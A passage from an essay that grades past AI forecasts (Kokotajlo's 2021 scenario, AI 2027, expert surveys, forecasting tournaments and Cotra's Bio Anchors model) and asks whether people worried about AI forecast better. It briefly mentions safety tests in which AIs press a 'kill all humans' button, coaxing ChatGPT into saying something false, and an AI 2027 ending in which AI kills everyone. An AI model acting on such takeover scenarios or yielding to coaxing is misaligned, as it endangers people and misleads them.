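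His most impressive predictions were about how people would use the models. He imagined a model writing "notes-to-self" to guide its next step. In the story this works badly in 2024, but by 2025 companies care less about size and more about letting models run longer before they answer. OpenAI released o1, which works this way, in September 2024, and competitors soon followed. Kokotajlo also described "bureaucracies", in which several AI components share a task, with one calling another and a third reviewing the work. Programmers now call these agent frameworks. In the story they make AI assistants useful for serious work in 2026, a prediction he and Collier both consider accurate.

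Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply kept asking what the obvious next step was with the available technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

He also expected a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. The United States introduced its main export controls in October 2022. The direction was fairly easy to foresee, because it already had tariffs on Chinese goods and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020.

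A less famous correct prediction is about safety research. In the 2025 chapter, researchers set traps for AIs and find that some will press a "kill all humans" button. Nobody is shocked, because the right setup can get the same AIs to say almost anything, such as that Islam is true. Collier agrees that confusing experiments like these were common in 2025, as were arguments about them. Kokotajlo later tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing.

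### What he got wrong

Much of the story is about propaganda. Governments and political campaigns train models to shift people's opinions, using polls to measure what works. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment system.

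Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". In 2021 many technology companies seemed to lean left and moderate their sites accordingly, and he assumed this would continue and provoke a reaction. He added that AI propaganda might be as powerful as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He may be right, but almost any failed prediction about hidden influence could be defended in the same way.

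The split internet is easier to check, and it did not happen. In early 2025 Kokotajlo joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's founding of Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track lol", though he noted that many left-wing users had stayed on Twitter. A year later he counted the prediction as a failure for that reason. The story also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election. Harris became the Democratic candidate but lost to Trump.

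Kokotajlo expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The 2025 grader found that seven had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. The shortage got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect AGI soon tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had also predicted no self-driving cars and no visible effect on economic growth. He was right about growth but too pessimistic about self-driving cars, since Waymo was selling many driverless rides by 2024. That error supports his claim that he did not always underestimate how long things take in the physical world.

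Kokotajlo was right that companies would build agents by combining language models with the trial-and-error training of game-playing programs, but wrong that they would use games to do it. He expected AIs to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The AIs would learn partly by playing large numbers of people online, and companies would then use the same kind of training to make assistants. Meta's program Cicero reached a strong human level at Diplomacy in November 2022, but its opponents did not know that they were playing a machine. Companies later trained their agents mainly on coding, mathematics and web research. Kokotajlo now thinks he could have caught his mistake with some simple arithmetic, because processing video frames is expensive and a ChatGPT that plays Minecraft would not earn much.

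### What other informed people expected

If most people in the field expected all this in 2021, the essay shows that Kokotajlo was well informed, but not that he was better at forecasting than his peers. Some evidence supports this reading. He later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the essay seemed about right. Chatbots were already a business, and the day after publishing he added a note that they had ten million active users in China. He took his forecasts of falling costs largely from Cotra's work, with some adjustments. Others were also thinking about notes-to-self. Within months, Google researchers published experiments showing that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps.

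Other forecasts from the same month were more cautious. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt published predictions by professional forecasters, who expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to rise from 7% to 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. A Google model scored 50% in mid-2022.

We can set a baseline for the size of the largest training run by extending the earlier trend. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and the largest runs had been doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, the largest run would use 4 × 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2023 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ was close to the trend for 2023, but he also predicted that growth would pause in 2024. At the end of 2024, the trend was four times Llama 3.1's figure and his estimate was 1.3 times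 it, a modest improvement on the baseline.

The best baseline for the whole essay would be equally detailed stories written in August 2021 by other people who followed the field as closely. Kokotajlo had hoped others would write some. A weaker substitute would be to search that year's papers, forum posts and company plans for each of the 35 statements, and give extra credit for those that hardly anyone else had made.

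### AI 2027 as a second test

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published a sequel, *AI 2027*. They again wrote one period at a time, but this time they scrapped their first complete draft and started over. They also used extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026, speed up AI research in 2027, and lead to superintelligence by about the start of 2028. In one ending the companies race on and AI kills everyone, and in the other they slow down in time.

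The title AI 2027 makes its authors sound surer of the date than they were. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they saw about an 80% chance that real progress would be slower. Kokotajlo's own median for when AI research takes off was 2028, while the scenario puts it in mid-2027. If we read his median as mid-2028, he expected the scenario's 27 months of progress to take 39 months, which is 69% of its pace.

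The authors' own grade was close to that. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though some were easy, such as a description of training methods that companies already used.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
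| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Averaged individually, the fifteen predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. The authors sensibly reported an average by category instead, even though it lowered their score. They graded themselves more leniently on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104% of the pace implied by their 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 66% figure is the fairer grade because the graph is what readers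 saw in 2025.

Other people's checks gave similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that a system built around GPT-5 set the best score on a test of computer use on October 3, passing the level that the AI 2027 scenario had projected for August 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the consultant Johannes Haus split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and put progress at about 70% of what the scenario projected until late in 2026. *Media Monitor* also reports that MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely right about revenue, data centers, coding and hacking, but much weaker on the effects on society. The 2025 grader had noticed the same pattern in "What 2026 Looks Like".

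A pace of 65% to 70% compares well with other forecasts from 2025, most of which predicted too little progress. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies. Todd says a good rule would have been to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen, a pace of 33% to 100%. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 guessed only half of the AI companies' actual revenue, while AI 2027 was nearly exact. Like AI 2027, they were too optimistic about SWE-bench.

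In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is right, AI is already speeding up progress as much as the scenario forecast for about April 2027, five months ahead of schedule. This is hard to reconcile with February's grade, which put progress at 65% of the forecast pace. At that pace, the real world in November would have reached only about April 2026 in the scenario. Either progress has sped up sharply since February, or at least one of the two measures is misleading.

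FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three of the authors moving toward later dates during 2025, and two of them returning to earlier ones in early 2026. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, and they published each revision. But the later revisions don't count in AI 2027's favor, and their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one in November, which would be a penalty of more than 4.6 bits under log scoring.

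### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario and its authors' updates rely on the wrong measurements. He compared the scenario's task lengths with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. For September 2026, he extrapolated METR's benchmark to tasks of 26.7 hours. His ratios imply that the companies' figures were about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts.

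Naam's OpenAI data come from a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. So they probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, about ten times the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. The agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently.

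Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with Naam's figures, because a system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at many shorter ones. Naam also lists his critics' replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

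His comparison casts doubt on the inference that AI able to complete long benchmark tasks could also automate research. It does not show that AI 2027 was wrong about METR's benchmark, where progress was on or somewhat behind schedule. METR (2026) had warned about that inference in January, noting that its tasks are self-contained while most human work lasting months involves collaboration. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from task lengths has "huge weaknesses". They did not know what length would correspond to replacing programmers, or whether any finite length would. They have since added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

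Naam makes a strong case against treating the task-length curve as a countdown. METR's work at Anthropic is a more direct test because it is an attempt to measure the speed of progress itself. But outsiders can't check the most important evidence.

### Scenarios as forecasts

Critics have also objected to the scenario format. Gary Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Kokotajlo considers scenarios a complement to forecasts with probabilities. Writing out every step can show that an idea is more or less plausible than it seemed, and can raise new questions. While writing the 2026 chapter in 2021, he realized that people would constantly ask chatbots about their feelings and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He guessed that flat denials would be unpopular and give way to something more interesting. He thinks he was partly right but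 probably gave too much weight to market pressure.

Detail makes a scenario useful, but it can also make it too persuasive. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone. Readers of AI 2027 can make the same mistake, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture even though it also makes it less likely to be true.

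A story by itself also gives no probabilities, so we can't grade it with Brier or log scores. AI 2027 was published with a quantitative model alongside its story. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, attacked the model at length and advised people to make plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the project had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a fair defence of having a model, but it does little to help readers decide how much weight to give it.

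The authors also use the story to update their forecast. They compare events with it, estimate the pace, and adjust their expectations. In February, they estimated that events were moving at 65% of the story's pace, so a takeoff that happened during 2027 in the story would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. This method works if the story has the right steps in the right order and only the speed is wrong. If getting from benchmark tasks to real research takes a step that the story leaves out, as Naam's data suggest it might, stretching the timeline by a constant factor won't correct the forecast.

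## Scoring surveys and tournaments: did the worried forecast better than others?

Kokotajlo's scenarios show how well one worried forecaster did. To learn whether worried people in general forecast AI better than others, we need many people's answers to the same questions. Several studies since 2016 have collected them, and we now know many of the outcomes. Almost every group underestimated AI progress in the areas where it was fastest. People who follow AI closely have sometimes forecast better than generalists, but none of the studies shows that people who fear a catastrophe are more accurate than equally well-informed people who don't.

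### What AI researchers expected

The longest series is AI Impacts' survey of researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes four rounds, the latest from December 2024. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

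Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give it for the first three surveys:

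| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although OpenAI released GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 in those years. It then moved thirteen years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Researchers who had expected such systems would have had little reason to change their dates, so many respondents were evidently surprised. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. The 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024 seem to expect advanced AI even sooner, since AI Impacts sums up their view of it as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

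The dates deserve little trust, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded and what form the answer takes. When AI Impacts asked other respondents in 2023 about the automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves involves several judgement calls. AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same from one survey to the next, so the changes between surveys are more informative than any single date.

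Respondents also predicted dates for smaller milestones, many of which we can now score. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, and AI to write a high-school history essay by about 2026. AI reached the essay milestone well before the laundry one. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed the milestones in 2023 for Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They judged the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated overall, though games and robotics had progressed more slowly than expected and language faster. That gives some support to Alexander's joke that these respondents were the only people who predicted the AI revolution.

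The 2022 answers were worse, even though the respondents had six more years of evidence. They expected AI to take years to write the history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

The largest error so far concerns mathematics. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the date was about 2054. It seems to have moved a few years later, though AI Impacts may have processed the answers differently. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, less than two years after that survey. A strict grader might object that a person guided the work, but that would hardly make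 2054 an accurate forecast. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and the same proof meets that description.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score than milestone forecasts, because each benchmark gives a number on a fixed day. The forecasts Jacob Steinhardt published in August 2021 came from a contest his research group ran on the platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results as of June 30, 2022.

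On MATH, the set of competition problems, the best score had been 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams on subjects from law to physics, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%, which they had also considered very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat slower at resisting images altered to fool a network.

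Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. One day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing only partly excuses the forecasters, who had given almost no probability to a jump that size at any point in the year.

Steinhardt noted that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain some of the overconfidence. Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest, thought the true score would very probably have fallen above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, with no such limit, from Samotsvety, a group chosen for its good record and its interest in AI. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH record would pass 50% by 2026.

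Steinhardt had done no better. He counts as an early safety researcher because he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, yet in 2021 he had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly aggressive. He thinks the typical machine learning researcher would have been further off. He and MATH's other creators had been misled by extending the trend they could see. They had written that accuracy was rising "very slowly with model size" and that progress would need new algorithms.

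After this, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. He forecast both well. He ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with himself and Hypermind's forecasters last. He was grading himself on only two questions, but he had published his reasoning in advance, and he found that he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

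In the XPT, the 2022 tournament that supplied the Olympiad probabilities, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, first alone and then after trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

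| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better on all four questions, although neither group expected what happened. Multiplying the ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this assumes that the questions are independent. They aren't, because better language models raised all four results at once. The four questions together therefore give more evidence than one would, but much less than four independent ones.

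Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical scores. One reason is that the experts were less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy about AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

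Both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, which looks especially odd now. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 while the tournament was still running, had already cost more than the lower figure. A reader of Planned Obsolescence found in the tournament's report that the experts, the better-informed group, had started with much higher figures. The discussions persuaded them to lower those figures, which made their forecast less accurate.

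Individual participants failed to beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating "no change" but not of beating the trend. However, a forecaster who relies on trends has to choose one, and the MATH example shows that the obvious choice can be badly wrong when a benchmark is new and scores are low.

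### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on the benchmarks of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, which 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
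|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
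| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is partly an accident of pooling two groups that erred in opposite directions. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 that raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and o3 had already passed it before 2025 began. The median from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

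The respondents' ranges are better evidence of skill. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even from the correct figure. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and Epoch AI counts this as having happened.

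The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project in the summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, joined in August 2025 and in October 2026 compared the forecasts with what had happened.

| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
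| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annual revenue rate of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
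| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Not given | 5.7% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answering between April 20 and May 11 expected a time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within that range. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

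Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that when a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can stay low for years and then rise quickly.

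Todd found that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. The conclusion about company leaders is less certain because executives choose what to predict, seldom attach probabilities and have products to sell, whereas the panelists answered fixed questions with numbers. Todd's rule of thumb for discounting executives' promises summarizes their statements, and we can't compute a Brier score from it.

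Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone here too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This forecast was only slightly better than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2054, although it sounds much better. If we spread each forecast evenly over the years, the LEAP experts gave about a 5% chance of a solution by November 2026, and the AI Impacts respondents about 3%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027. He found few people who had predicted the advance. One was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose July 2025 forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

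### Did worry go with accuracy?

AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at certain conferences, whatever they thought about risk, so it would be a mistake to score its surveys as "ordinary researchers" against "the worriers". In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many had entered the field after early safety researchers made the forecasts examined so far. Grace and colleagues also warn that the respondents are experts in AI research but may not be especially good at forecasting.

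But the respondents who forecast these late dates were a mixed group, and many shared some of the early safety researchers' concerns. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. More than half considered giving AI the right goals a very important problem, or among the most important in the field.

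The XPT offers the most direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

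This result rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which pushes the measured correlation toward zero. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as the price of hydrogen, so someone who understood language models very well could still lose points on them.

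On the four AI results alone, the more worried group did better. In the XPT, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts came from circles where people worry about AI. But the experts also knew more about the technology, and we can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of worry by comparing two group averages. An expert who followed the research in July 2022 would have heard about Minerva, but many superforecasters apparently had not. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, when the record was already 50%.

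The AI Digest survey comes closer to comparing people with similar knowledge. Its respondents were mostly early in their careers in AI, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI compared those who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted the benchmark results slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, this comparison grouped people by timeline, and people can expect human-level AI soon without fearing it.

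Some prominent worriers did very well in the same survey. Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members who had agreed to be named came 10th, 16th and 41st (Kokotajlo) out of 413. If their ranks had been random, the chance of all three finishing in the top tenth would have been about one in a thousand. They also seem to have agreed to be named when they submitted their forecasts, in which case they could not have hidden a bad result. However, they forecast AI for a living and competed mostly with readers of a newsletter, so one would expect them to win whether or not they were worried.

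Even these forecasters made large errors. Cotra's scoring of the same forecasts in Planned Obsolescence shows that Cotra's own were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and too low on revenue, which was about $30.5 billion rather than the predicted $17 billion. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI's abilities. In January, Cotra was about 80% confident in each of five predictions of what AI would still be unable to do by the end of the year, including writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or computer science journal. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how, by the summer, Cotra thought that this prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. The AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

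One more comparison, on FrontierMath, favors the worriers. In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel forecast less. So a largely worried group, with half a year less information, expected more progress in one year than a broader panel expected in two. The groups may have started from different baselines, since OpenAI reported 24% for o3 and Epoch AI's tests gave about 19%. That would explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. FrontierMath is also only one benchmark, and the same worried group overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

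The evidence favors attention to the field over worry about AI as the explanation for better forecasts. Steinhardt was as much a safety researcher in 2021, when he thought the MATH forecasts looked too aggressive, as in 2022, when he predicted the next year's scores well. By then he had seen a forecast fail and had worked out in detail where improvements might come from.

### What a direct comparison would need

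In a proper test, researchers would measure how worried people are before the outcomes are known, ask everyone the same questions about AI, and compare worried and unworried people with similar experience. They would need enough questions that one advance could not decide the result. To test the early safety researchers, they would also need probability forecasts that those researchers made before 2020, on questions that other people answered at the time. Hardly any such forecasts exist, and nobody can collect them now, so the surveys can at best show whether worried people forecast well today.

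Some of the data for that is already available. AI Impacts has published anonymized answers from its 2023 survey, in which 2,704 people said how good or bad they expected human-level AI to be. Each respondent also estimated when AI would reach four of the 39 milestones. For each milestone that AI has since reached, an analyst could check whether the accuracy of the roughly 250 people who forecast it varied with how worried they were. AI Digest has individual forecasts from hundreds of people, and Binksmith and colleagues have already plotted them by how much risk the respondents saw. The next step would be to plot the forecasts' scores in the same way.

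LEAP should eventually provide more evidence, because the same people keep answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics. The panel's forecasts also differ widely from the AI Futures Project's. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's middle date for it is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. That is a lower bar, but the two forecasts are so far apart that the next few years should make clear which is more accurate.

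An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to the right design. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The project is too small to show much about worriers in general, but neither group will be able to dismiss the questions as irrelevant afterwards, because both helped look for them.

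The remaining short-range XPT questions also resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

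## Taking a forecast apart: Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, written at Open Philanthropy and posted in September 2020, derives a date for transformative AI from separate estimates, several of which we can now check. We can learn less from a survey date that turns out wrong, because nobody can see which of the respondents' beliefs produced it.

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 techniques, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount. She then estimated how much computation the richest AI project could buy in each future year. The forecast is the first year the project could afford the training. People usually call the model "Bio Anchors" because the first estimate uses biological anchors, which are comparisons with brains and evolution.

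### How much computation a mind might need

*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten guide to the report, gives the main numbers. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is roughly equivalent to one arithmetic operation, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than nature, so a machine would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to match the brain.

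That is the computation needed to run such a system, and training it takes far more. Cotra estimated from the scaling laws of the time that a network this large would need on the order of 10¹³ training examples. The computation per example depends on the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it learns how well it did. This takes a second when playing a slot machine but might take years when starting a company. Cotra's short horizon averaged about 32 seconds, so training would take 10¹³ × 32 × 10¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. The medium horizon is a thousand times longer (about nine hours), and the long horizon is a thousand times longer than that (about a year).

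Cotra added three other anchors and gave each of the six a weight. The table uses Alexander's rounded figures.

| Anchor | Reasoning | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after about a year | 10³⁶ | 15% |
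| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 10⁹ seconds it takes to grow up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals, each doing 10⁵ operations a second, for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome holds, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

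Some of these anchors are odd. The evolution anchor treats every animal as a nematode worm, on the grounds that all other animals add a negligible amount to the total. The lifetime anchor is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-4's training probably used about twenty times as much compute as the anchor, but GPT-4 did not transform the economy. Taken at face value, the lifetime anchor has already failed, though Cotra gave it little weight.

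### From a requirement to a year

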